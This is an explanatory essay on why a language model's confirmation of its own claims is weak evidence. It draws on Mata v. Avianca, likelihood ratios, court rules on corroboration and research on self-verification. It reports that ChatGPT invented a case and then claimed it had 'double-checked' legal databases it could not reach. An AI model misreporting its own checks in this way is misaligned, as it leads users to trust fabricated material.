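# Why asking a model to substantiate its own claims is not independent verification

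## What a self-check is and when a check counts as evidence

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes equally fluent text whether or not the text is true. People who doubt a model's answer often ask the same model whether the answer is right, repeat the question, or request a source. A self-check is any request that a model confirm, judge, repeat or support its own claim. The reply is sometimes a good reason to believe the claim more, but it can also just restate the claim.

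The best-known self-check took place in 2023, during a lawsuit in a New York federal court. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an alleged injury on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents to counter this argument. He thought it was a very sophisticated search engine, according to the declaration reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*. ChatGPT supplied several cases, chief among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, an appeals court decision that does not exist. Mata's side cited it, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find it, and the court ordered copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the copies and filed what it produced.

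He also asked ChatGPT three direct questions, and the AI Incident Database's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023) gives the wording. When he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, the reply was yes, followed by the same name and citation as before. He asked for the source, and the reply gave none. It contained an apology for some earlier confusion and a claim that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases of American case law. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, the reply was that they were real and in the same databases.

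None of these replies depended on anything outside the model. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published that March, that its models could learn only from their training data and, without added tools, could only output text. A web browser was just becoming available to a small first group of users. The first reply could therefore draw only on training and on the conversation so far, which already contained the case's name and citation. The second described a check that never took place. As the programmer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, ChatGPT could not double-check. The third made a claim about the contents of two databases that the system could not access.

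Other people's checks provided even better evidence. Judge P. Kevin Castel reported the results in his June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*. The clerk of the appeals court found no party named Varghese in any case since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010. The docket number printed on the "decision" belonged to a different case, as did the volume and page. If ChatGPT's replies had depended on what Westlaw held, they would have been the opposite.

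Asking the model for more text did not help either. The copies had docket numbers, captions and the names of real judges, which reassured Schwartz. But the text of *Varghese* cited other decisions that do not exist, and another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent. Schwartz said at the hearing that he had believed the site was drawing on "some source I did not have access to" (Fortune, 2023).

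It is not entirely clear when Schwartz asked the three questions. In his *Affidavit* (2023), he presented the replies as assurances that had misled him. Two weeks later he declared that he had asked only after the judge called the cases bogus, when he already suspected as much. Castel counted the shifting story as a sign of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the firm, Schwartz and the colleague who signed the filings. The timing affects how much Schwartz is to blame, but not what the replies were worth as evidence. The firm's own lawyers, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, conceded in *Memorandum of Law* (2023) that he should have gone to "an independent source" once anyone questioned the cases. Other lawyers have since repeated the mistake, including some at a major firm, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Major Law Firm's ChatGPT Fail* (2025) recounts.

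### Forms of self-check

Schwartz's questions combined several things that researchers treat separately. The simplest is self-verification, in which someone shows the model a question and the answer it gave, and asks whether the answer is correct. The model's verdict can be a single word, a score from 0 to 100, or a probability that it never writes out. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a researcher can ask "true or false?" and read off the probability of "True". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probability over variant spellings of the word. The phrasing of the request affects the result somewhat. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, and the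 scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to move 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

Repeated sampling works differently because the model doesn't judge its own answers. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Self-consistency means asking the question many times, taking the most common answer, and often treating its share of the runs as the confidence. If seven of ten runs give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes this as f\*/n, where n is the number of runs and f\* is the number that gave the most common answer.

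When Schwartz asked "what is your source", he was requesting a generated citation, which is a reference the model supplies for its own claim. The reference may come from the model's training or from a search tool. In 2023, the one Schwartz requested had to come from training. ChatGPT now has search on by default, according to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, so the same question today may return a page that somebody else wrote.

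Instead, the model told him it had done the work, using the phrase "upon double-checking". That is a claim about the model's own conduct, and it needs support as much as the claim about the case did. OpenAI's help page similarly warns that ChatGPT's answer to "Did you write this essay?" is not reliable evidence of who wrote the essay.

### What a verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio measures all of these on one scale. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a checker that passes or fails answers, the ratio for a pass is the share of right answers it passes divided by the share of wrong answers it passes (the false acceptance rate).

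How much a pass should raise confidence in an answer depends on how often the checker passes wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 60% of the time, and a checker passes 90% of the right answers. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right, and the checker passes 54 of them. If it also passes 70% of the 40 wrong answers, 28 more get through, so 54 of the 82 passed answers are right. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and a pass raises confidence from 60% to about 66%. If the checker passes only 10% of the wrong answers, 4 get through, so 54 of the 58 passed answers are right. The ratio is then 9, and a pass raises confidence to about 93%.

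The same sum is quicker in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and multiplying them by 9 gives 13.5, which is 93% again. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this rule for checkers whose errors are independent of the answering model's, and concludes from it that one pass can never multiply the odds by more than the checker's ratio, however the answer was produced. A fail is also evidence, lowering confidence to 33% if it comes from the first checker and to 14% if it comes from the second.

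A checker's overall accuracy can hide how weak its pass is as evidence. In this example, a checker that passes every answer is accurate 60% of the time, but its pass is no evidence that an answer is right, because it passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, a ratio of 1. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports a model that came close to this. On a set of mathematics problems, it passed all 385 of its right answers and 100 of its 115 wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.15.

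The measurement also depends on whose wrong answers were used. A checker might catch 90% of others' mistakes but far fewer of its own, and then the ratio of 9 would not apply to a self-check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore calculates both rates separately for each pair of answering and checking models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that checkers do pass more wrong answers when the answers resemble their own output.

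By this standard, the *Mata* exchange doesn't establish the ratio, which depends on how often ChatGPT confirmed real cases and how often it confirmed invented ones. A single invented case isn't enough to estimate either rate. The replies may have been less automatic than they look. When Willison asked ChatGPT that May for a summary of *Varghese*, it sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes apologized that it could find no information. He asked for a summary, not whether the case was real, but a user who saw both kinds of reply would have had a reason to worry.

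### Independence

Suppose the first checker, whose ratio is 1.3, checks the answer again, and any later verdict always repeats the first. After a first pass, a second pass is certain whether the answer is right or wrong, so its ratio is 1 divided by 1, which is 1. Confidence stays at 66% after two passes or ten. Someone who counted each of ten passes as fresh evidence would multiply the odds by 1.3 ten times and end up about 95% sure.

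Repeated checks by a real model tend to fall between repeating the first verdict and judging the answer independently. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own chance of passing the check, with some almost certain to pass every time. Suppose that 20 of the 40 wrong answers above always pass, that each of the others passes 40% of the time, and that right answers never fail. The false acceptance rate is 70%, as before. Repeated checks will weed out the second 20 but never the first 20, so confidence in an answer never rises above 60 out of 80, or 75%, however many times it passes.

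A second report is worth its full ratio if it is independent of the first *given the truth or falsity of the claim*. Independent reports can still be similar, as when two good witnesses describe the same event. But among false claims, the second checker must be no more likely to pass those the first passed than those the first rejected, and the same must hold among true claims. So evidence is independent of a claim when its errors do not come from the same cause as the claim's errors.

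This is why we can learn so little from agreement alone. Two independent checkers that each pass 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will agree 82% of the time because both track the truth. Two copies of a useless checker will agree 100% of the time. To tell these cases apart, we have to check whether the two err on the same wrong answers. Meyer and colleagues did something like this with 100 trivia questions, drawing three extra answers to each. One model made nine errors, and on four of them all three extra answers supported the error. For a second model, this happened on two of eight errors. When four answers share one misconception, they are in effect a single piece of evidence.

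A check that isn't independent can still be evidence. On the same questions, the confidence those models stated with their answers was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 95% of the time, though they made so few errors that the exact figure is uncertain. The scores helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones even though the same training had produced both the scores and the answers. In *Mata*, by contrast, whatever made ChatGPT likely to generate the name and citation of *Varghese* probably also made it likely to generate "yes, it is a real case".

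People disagree about how much weight to give such results, and they take roughly three positions. The strictest is that a source cannot confirm itself, because even a well-calibrated score or a majority vote remains, in the words of *Certainty robustness* (2026), "a derivative of the model's training data and architecture". Others hold that a self-check is evidence whenever its measured likelihood ratio is above 1, regardless of where the reply came from. The third position is that a self-check's value depends on whether the reply gives other people something to test. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, a claim gains support only through checks that a human carries out, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim.

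## The case that a source cannot corroborate itself

The strict position draws its best arguments from the rules courts developed for deciding when one piece of evidence supports another. Judges were wary of convicting on certain kinds of testimony, such as that of an accomplice who blames his partner, so they looked for corroboration, meaning further evidence that confirms a witness and comes from a source independent of that witness. The classic definition dates from 1916, when Lord Reading, giving the English appeal court's judgment in *R v Baskerville*, held that corroboration "must be independent testimony" connecting the accused with the crime. *"Corroboration" Re-examined* (1988), a law review note on how courts in Singapore and Malaysia used this definition, explains that independence depends on where the evidence comes from, and that the person giving it need not be neutral. An accused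 man's own admission can corroborate the witness against him, but the witness's earlier account of the same events can't. Lawyers call the attempt to use that earlier account self-corroboration.

Lord Hewart explained why a source cannot corroborate itself in *R v Whitehead* (1929). If a girl who complained of an offence could corroborate herself, he said, she would need only to repeat her story some twenty-five times to get twenty-five corroborations. It is the same mistake to count ten passes as ten confirmations when the checker always repeats its first result.

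Baskerville's definition also requires that the support bear on the point in dispute. In *R v Everest* (1909), Mr Justice Darling imagined an accomplice who says that the prisoner stole a black pig on a Wednesday. A second witness who proves the colour and the day supports the accomplice's story, but gives no reason to think that the prisoner took the pig. Similarly, the real judges' names on the invented opinions in *Mata* gave no reason to think that the cases existed, since ChatGPT could supply such names for an invented case as easily as for a real one.

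### The letter and the worksheets

The Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Cooper* (2010) depended on how many sources the prosecution had. In May 2008 a police officer in Barrow-in-Furness stopped a lorry driver named John Cooper after seeing him hold a phone to his ear at the wheel. Cooper denied it and told the magistrates in January 2009 that he had no need to hold a phone, because a shop had fitted a hands-free kit to the lorry on 14 April, four weeks before the stop. He had paid in cash and his accountant had the receipt, so he produced a letter from the shop instead. In it Jason Thomas, the deputy manager, confirmed that he had fitted the kit on that date.

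The magistrates convicted Cooper anyway, and the police went to see Thomas. He told them that Cooper had come in on the day of the hearing to ask for the letter. Thomas was willing to confirm that the lorry had a kit, but he couldn't remember when he had fitted it, and he asked Cooper instead of checking his records. The date in the shop's letter therefore came from Cooper. Thomas would have written "14 April" whether or not it was true, so as evidence of the date the letter had a likelihood ratio of 1. It was still some evidence that Cooper had a kit, because Thomas knew that for himself. Independence has to be judged claim by claim, because a document can repeat what a man said on one point and still be independent of him on another. When a user asks a model about a case by name and citation, and the model repeats both in a reply that the case is real, the user is in much the same position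 as the magistrates were with the letter.

Thomas then checked his records, which suggested that he had fitted the kit in July, two months after the officer stopped Cooper. Prosecutors charged Cooper with perjury. English law doesn't allow a perjury conviction "solely upon the evidence of one witness" that the statement was false. The prosecution had Thomas, who remembered no dates, and his worksheets. The sheet for Cooper's lorry was in Thomas's handwriting and dated only "Friday". Thomas had found it filed among the papers for 24 to 26 July, and 25 July was a Friday. The trial judge told the jury that they could not convict on Thomas's word alone but could treat the worksheets as the additional evidence the law required, and they convicted Cooper.

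On appeal the prosecution defended this direction by arguing, reasonably, that Thomas had made the records in the ordinary course of business, with no thought of a trial, and had no reason to falsify them. The Court of Appeal accepted that business records can be evidence, but pointed out that they "do not emerge from nowhere", and Thomas had made these. He could not give a date without the sheets, and it took his account of the filing system to turn their "Friday" into 25 July. The judges concluded that he was the single source of both the testimony and the sheets, and quashed the conviction. They added that records from more than one person, each independently supporting the charge, would have satisfied the law.

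The worksheets were probably decent evidence, and the court did not find that they were wrong. A sheet from April was unlikely to end up among the papers for late July. But the whole case against Cooper depended on Thomas's filing and honesty, and if either had failed, the testimony and the documents would have failed together. The strict position's main insight is that someone who asks a model for a claim, then for a summary of the evidence, and then for the text of the source may end up with three documents that all depend on the model as much as the sheets depended on Thomas.

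### When repetition counts

American courts do accept a witness's earlier statements for one purpose, which is to answer a charge that the witness has recently made the story up. The Supreme Court set the limits of this use in *Tome v. United States* (1995). Tome and his ex-wife were in a bitter custody dispute over their small daughter, and prosecutors charged him with sexually abusing her. The defence suggested that the girl had invented the abuse so that she could live with her mother. To rebut this, the prosecution introduced earlier statements in which she had told adults the same story. At oral argument in the Supreme Court, Tome's lawyer counted seven of these statements, and according to the defence she made all of them after she had the motive to lie.

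The court held, by five votes to four, that such statements are admissible under this rule only if the witness made them before the alleged motive arose. Bullock and Gardner (1997), in *Prior Consistent Statements and the Premotive Rule*, explain the reasoning, which predates the case. If a witness said the same thing before she had any reason to lie, the motive can't explain the story. If she said it afterwards, the motive could have produced both that statement and her testimony, so the jury learns very little from the repetition. They quote a North Carolina court, which wrote in 1878 that "a falsehood may be repeated as often as the truth."

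A witness's earlier statement can lend some support to his testimony, as it did in the Third Circuit case *United States v. Frazier* (2006). Phillip Mercurio, a Pittsburgh police officer, chased a man who dropped a bag of crack cocaine. At a hearing the next year, he testified that he went back for the bag after the chase. At trial he testified that he had picked it up on the way, and the defence suggested that he had changed his story to help secure a conviction. The trial judge let Mercurio's partner testify that he had asked Mercurio "did you get it?" while they waited for backup that night, and that Mercurio had said yes. Mercurio gave that answer long before the hearing, so it could not have resulted from any motive to change his account afterwards. The appeals court upheld the ruling.

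Bullock and Gardner think *Tome* makes the timing requirement too rigid, because people's motives come and go and juries can weigh a late statement for themselves. But they concede that the rule gives the right result in the vast majority of cases. A 2014 amendment allowed earlier statements to answer some other attacks on a witness, such as a charge of faulty memory, but kept the timing requirement for charges of fabrication.

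The same reasoning applies to models if we replace the motive with the suspected cause of the error. Repetition can help rule out one suspected cause while leaving others untested. Suppose a user worries that his leading question pushed the model into its answer. If the model gives the same answer in a new conversation without the leading question, the question probably wasn't to blame. But if he worries that the model picked up a false belief in training, he has no earlier statement to appeal to, because every answer it has given him came after its training.

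### Bootstraps

American courts met a more circular version of the problem in conspiracy trials. They exclude most out-of-court statements as hearsay, but a prosecutor may use one conspirator's statements against another after showing that there was a conspiracy and that both belonged to it. In *Glasser v. United States* (1942), the Supreme Court required this proof to come from outside the statement itself, since otherwise "hearsay would lift itself by its own bootstraps to the level of competent evidence." Most federal appeals courts came to read this as barring judges from considering the statement at all when deciding whether there was a conspiracy.

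The U.S. Supreme Court relaxed the rule in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). An FBI informant had arranged to sell a kilogram of cocaine to Angelo Lonardo, who told him in a recorded call that a "gentleman friend" had some questions about it. They agreed that Lonardo would take the cocaine to the friend, who would be waiting in his car in a hotel parking lot. Bourjaily was waiting there, and agents arrested both men just after Lonardo put the cocaine in Bourjaily's car. They also found more than $20,000 in cash. Bourjaily argued that the judge should have ignored the recordings when deciding whether he and Lonardo were conspirators. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for six of the nine justices, disagreed. He reasoned that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, let a judge consider almost anything when deciding whether evidence is admissible. He also argued that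 pieces of evidence too weak to prove a point separately can prove it together.

That last argument is right, but it depends on where the pieces come from. Lonardo could have invented a friend on the telephone, but the friend turned up in the parking lot at the agreed time with $20,000. Without that meeting, there would have been only Lonardo's word, and repeating it over several calls would have added little. Courts reason similarly about informants' tips that the police have partly confirmed.

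The justices did not decide whether the recordings alone would have been enough. A 1997 amendment to Rule 801(d)(2) settled that question. The judge must consider the statement, but it does not by itself establish the conspiracy or the defendant's part in it. The same test applies to people who claim to speak for someone else. If a man says "I am the company's agent", a court considers his words but needs other evidence before it treats him as one.

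This rule is milder than the one in *Cooper* and a better model for self-checks. It allows a self-report to count as some evidence, but not to settle whether the reporter is reliable. ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese* resembles the man's claim to be an agent and needs the same kind of outside support.

### Newspapers and fuel gauges

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein examines the same mistake outside the courtroom in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a man who is unsure whether he remembers a train's departure time correctly and checks by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein replies that the remembered page can confirm the time only if the memory of the page can itself be tested. Otherwise the man is like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it reports is true.

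A second copy of the same newspaper can reveal that a smudge turned a 3 into an 8 in the first, but it can't reveal a reporter's error, because the press printed that error in every copy. Similarly, running a model again can expose a slip that happened by chance on one run, but a misconception from training may turn up every time.

Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge without ever having checked that it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right. She does this many times, collects a perfect record, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Each step looks harmless, but the record is no evidence of reliability. She never compared the gauge with anything but itself, so a broken gauge would have produced the same record.

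Vogel was attacking reliabilism, a theory on which a belief can be knowledge simply because a reliable process produced it. If the gauge works, the theory seems to imply that Roxanne has knowledge at every step, including the last. Stewart Cohen, in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), showed that the same problem affects any view on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. In his example, a father tells his son that a table in a shop is red. The boy wonders whether it might be a white table under red lights. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. His reasoning is valid, but it wouldn't reassure anyone.

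A benchmark can go wrong in the same way. If a model writes the answer key for its own exam and then gives the same answers when tested, it will score 100% no matter how many of them are false.

Cohen saw that if we can't trust a source until we have confirmed its reliability with another, we must confirm the second source too, and eventually we run out. We check our eyesight with our hands and our memory with written notes that we have to read, but we have no way to check all our faculties without relying on some of them. Philosophers still disagree about how to solve this problem. Roxanne's is much easier, because she can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick.

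A driver can learn something about a fuel gauge from the gauge alone by reading it twice while the car is parked. If it jumps from full to empty, she knows it is faulty. If it could have jumped but didn't, that is slight evidence that it works, though a gauge stuck on "full" would pass the same test. So a source can provide some evidence about itself. However, a self-check provides no evidence if its result could not have been different, and only weak evidence if the most likely faults would not have changed the result.

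### What the corroboration rules got wrong

Legal corroboration rules have a bad history. For much of the twentieth century, common-law courts treated people who reported sexual offences as suspect witnesses, as they did accomplices. *Skewering the Credibility of Women* (2000) follows an early example, the 1913 trial in Perth, Western Australia, of an innkeeper accused of sexually abusing a 13-year-old girl, Ila Collins. Everyone who heard her testify seems to have found her credible, but that was not enough. The state's criminal code barred a conviction for this offence on the uncorroborated testimony of one witness, and lawyers and judges took a narrow view of what could corroborate hers. The article traces the requirement to an untested assumption that women and girls tend to lie about sexual offences.

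Legislatures have since removed most of these rules. Canada dropped its statutory requirement in 1976 and later forbade judges to instruct juries on the subject. Most Australian jurisdictions relaxed their rules, and England abolished the compulsory warning to juries in 1994. *Skewering the Credibility of Women* adds that the practical change was smaller because judges kept cautioning juries in other words.

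The reform is a serious objection to any version of the strict position that treats uncorroborated evidence as worthless. A single honest witness with a clear view of events can be excellent evidence, and most of what anyone knows about other people's lives rests on such testimony. The old rules fixed a witness's value by category, without checking how often people in that category were wrong. Someone who dismisses every self-check because a model produced it makes a similar mistake. But courts that dropped the corroboration requirement let juries convict on one good source without having to count the witness's repetition of her story as a second.

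Some courts have gone further and counted a witness's own earlier words as corroboration. Singapore's Evidence Act allows a party to prove a witness's earlier statement "in order to corroborate" her testimony if she made the statement at about the time of the event. *Corroboration Re-examined* was prompted by a case in which a judge treated what a 16-year-old had told a doctor within 14 hours of a rape as corroboration.

 

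In Scotland, whether a source can corroborate itself can decide trials, because Scots law still requires corroboration for every crime. Since 1938 Scottish courts had held that what a complainer (the Scottish term for the alleged victim) told people soon after the event could show that her story was consistent, but could not corroborate it, because both came from her. Seven judges reconsidered this rule in the High Court of Justiciary's *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023). A woman had come out of a man's flat crying and screaming that he had raped her, and two witnesses saw and heard her. The trial judge told the jury, as the law then required, that her words to them could not corroborate her evidence, and the jury found the case not proven.

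The judges held that her distress and a statement she made while distressed could each corroborate her account of the rape. "Neither is from the same source as the complainer's testimony," they wrote. They reasoned that the people who testify to the distress and the words are different witnesses, who report what they themselves saw and heard. They also considered an outburst straight after an event closer to a trace of the event than to a later description of it, unlike a story told after time to reflect, which remains hearsay. They stressed that there is no standard way to behave after a rape, so a lack of visible distress should not count against anyone.

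The second reason is much stronger. The boyfriend could confirm that she said it, but he had not seen what happened in the flat. If hearing a claim made the listener an independent source for it, Schwartz could have corroborated ChatGPT by testifying to what he read on his screen. That would be closer to authentication, which shows that an item is what its proponent says it is, but not that its contents are true. Her distress is better evidence because people are far more likely to come out of a flat screaming if something terrible has happened there than if nothing has, and she had had no time to make up a story. Its likelihood ratio is therefore well above 1, even though it comes from the same person as the testimony.

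A year later, nine judges considered a question the earlier decision had left open, whether a prompt statement can corroborate without any distress. They held in the High Court of Justiciary's *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (2024) that it can, and a majority held that it can corroborate both that a crime was committed and who committed it. Scottish Legal News' *Solicitors concerned at ruling on corroboration* (2024) reported that the vote was eight to one and that the Law Society of Scotland thought the effects would probably be far-reaching.

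Lady Paton, who had sat on the 2023 case, dissented on identity. She imagined a petrol station attendant who runs out at night, very distressed, and shouts to a customer that a gunman has robbed him, that the man's scarf slipped, and that it was Peter Smith, a local man. The attendant is honest but has mistaken the robber for Smith, who looks like him. There is no camera footage, fingerprint or other eyewitness, and Smith can't account for his movements that night. The open till, the missing cash and the attendant's distress all confirm a robbery, but they don't confirm that Smith did it. Only the attendant saw the robber's face, and the customer can only repeat the name. Lady Paton argued that speaking promptly made the attendant less likely to have invented something, but no less likely to have made an honest mistake.

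Lord Pentland replied that everyone in the case accepted that words spoken during a crime could corroborate an identification, and that her argument would rule those out too. That shows an inconsistency in the law, but it could be as much a reason to doubt the older rule as to extend it. The majority also worried that juries would struggle with a statement that counted for one purpose but not another, and relied on the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt to prevent wrongful convictions. These are good reasons for a simple courtroom rule, but they don't make the name a second piece of evidence. Lady Paton was right about the attendant, because one mistaken glimpse produced both the shout and the later identification.

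### How a model differs from a witness

Her distinction is useful for models, whose false claims usually look more like the attendant's mistake than a plan to deceive. Much of the law here is about lying. Under *Tome*, a judge must find out when a motive to lie arose, and the Scottish judges gave weight to promptness because it leaves little time to make up a story. Neither precaution helps much against a model that has learned something false, because it can repeat the error instantly and in any number of conversations.

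A model is also better suited to some tests than a witness is. A person who testifies twice remembers the first occasion and has a reason to stay consistent, whereas a user can question a model in a new conversation that contains no trace of its earlier answer. Cooper's letter would have been stronger evidence if Thomas had written down a date before Cooper told him one. A user can easily take the same precaution with a model by asking what a case decided without supplying the citation, or without revealing that the model mentioned the case before. The new answer still depends on the same training, but not on details supplied in the question.

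The bigger difference is that people can measure a model's error rates. A court hears one witness describe one event, usually with no record of how often she has been right about similar events, and it can't test her on a thousand more. Rules that count sources make some sense under these conditions, as a substitute for error rates that the court will never have. Suppose a tester asks a model whether each of 2,000 legal cases is real, when half are real and half are invented. If the model confirms 950 of the real cases and 900 of the invented ones, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is about 1.06, and Schwartz would have learned almost nothing from asking his question. If it confirms 950 and 50, the ratio is 19, and a "yes" is strong evidence even when the model itself cited the case. The ratio applies to a self-check only if the invented cases in the test are ones that the model itself made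 up.

None of this justifies Roxanne's method. The tester knows which cases are real because she looked them up in a law library or a database, which gives her a check independent of the model. If she had asked the model to mark the 2,000 answers, she would have been relying on it to check itself. The strict position is therefore right that a model can't establish its own reliability. But once someone else has measured that reliability, the results determine whether the model's verdict on a new claim is evidence.

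## The case that self-checks carry real evidence

Defenders of self-checks think there is good reason to expect a model's verdicts on its own answers to have a likelihood ratio above 1. The same model can use different computations to produce an answer and to judge it, and a mistake in one need not affect the other.

### Checking can be easier than answering

A model can catch a mistake in solving an equation by substituting its answer back in, because the substitution doesn't use the step that went wrong. To find the positive solution of 3x² − 10x − 77 = 0 with the quadratic formula, a model has to calculate 10² + 4 × 3 × 77 = 1,024, take the square root, which is 32, add 10 and divide by 6. That gives 7. To check 7, it calculates 3 × 49 − 70 − 77 and gets 0. If it mistakenly subtracts the 10 while solving, it gets 22/6, or about 3.67. Substituting that into the equation gives roughly −73,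 so the check fails. A wrong solution can pass only if the model makes another mistake that brings the total to exactly 0, so the false acceptance rate should be very low.

This check catches only mistakes made after the equation was written. If the model set up the wrong equation from a word problem, 7 will still satisfy that equation.

A model can't check a recalled date by substituting it back, as it could with the solution to an equation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If a user asked whether 15 June was right, the model would have to draw on the same retained information about Kalai that produced the date.

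Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of the claim that answering is harder than checking. They start with a base model, which has had only its initial training on a large body of text, and turn it into a checker that accepts any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The checker then judges an even mix of true statements and random false ones. Leaving out two correction terms, which are usually small, they show that

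error rate when producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate when checking them

If the checker misjudges 10% of the mix, the model should produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. Intuitively, a model can't reliably produce true statements without in effect ruling out false ones. This supports self-checks less than it seems to, because the false statements in the mix are random, whereas a self-check has to judge falsehoods that the model itself produced. The model tends to produce the falsehoods it finds most probable, and this checker accepts statements because they are probable.

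Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain from checking their own answers. They had each model answer every question 128 times and judge each answer, then kept only the answers it rated highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 60% of all the answers are right and 93% of the kept answers are right, the gap is 33 percentage points.

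On 3,610 trivia questions the gap was below one point for every model in the Qwen-2 family, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this because answering and checking a trivia question both depend on whether the model met the fact in training. Sudoku should have shown a larger gap, since anyone can check a finished four-by-four puzzle by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Checking did raise the share of puzzles the biggest Qwen-2 model solved from about 9% to about 26%, but all except the largest models gained almost nothing. A model has to be able to carry out a check to benefit from it, and Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training, but not checked sudoku.

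The trivia result may understate how well models can check facts in general. People can often recognise a name they could not recall, and models show a similar pattern. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. The researchers then tested commercial models on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.12, or about 6.7.

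That is good evidence from memory alone, but the researchers had made up the false scores, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject. The advantage also depends on how much the model has read about a subject. With very little text it can neither recall nor recognise a fact, and with plenty it can do both. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer, the models produced the new answer but also kept confirming the old one, so such a model could easily confirm an outdated claim.

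### Information that the answer leaves out

An answer also shows very little of the computation behind it. A model may come close to giving a different answer, and a reader who sees only the final words cannot tell. Defenders of self-checks argue that a follow-up question can reveal some of this information.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that made this idea popular. The researchers had Anthropic models answer questions, then asked each model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability of "True", which they called P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and missing-word prediction. Answers from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were far more likely to be right if P(True) was above 50%. Keeping only those answers helped larger models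 more, which the researchers took as a sign that checking improved faster than answering as models grew.

Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) tended to be near 50% whether or not the answer was right. Including twenty examples brought it much closer to the true success rate. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than a larger one's. They suggested that a model's own answers are hard for it to judge because they lie close to its boundary between true and false.

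Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues later looked inside the models instead of asking them. In *Inside-Out* (2025), they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They tested whether the probe could rank right answers above wrong ones on about 1,700 questions, using three fairly small open models. It beat every score based on the models' outputs, by 40% on average. P(True) was the best of those scores. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B strongly favoured "BMW", and P(True) gave 0.98 to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" clearly first.

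For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. So a model can contain information that asking it repeatedly is unlikely to bring out. But the probe could find this information only because the researchers had trained it on answers they had marked right or wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers could often detect the start of the right answer inside a model that was about to give a wrong one, but when they pushed the model to begin correctly, most of its full answers were still wrong.

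In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (April 2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested whether this kind of internal information affects a self-check. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer. They then showed it its answer, asked it to say yes or no to whether the answer was correct, and asked it to answer again. The model always chose its most probable next word, so its second answers could not improve through random sampling.

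The model confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Since 75.5% of the first answers were right, a yes raises confidence in an answer to about 82%. A no is much stronger evidence and lowers confidence to about 16%, because the model rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. The second answers were right 79.2% of the time, a gain of 3.7 points with no outside help.

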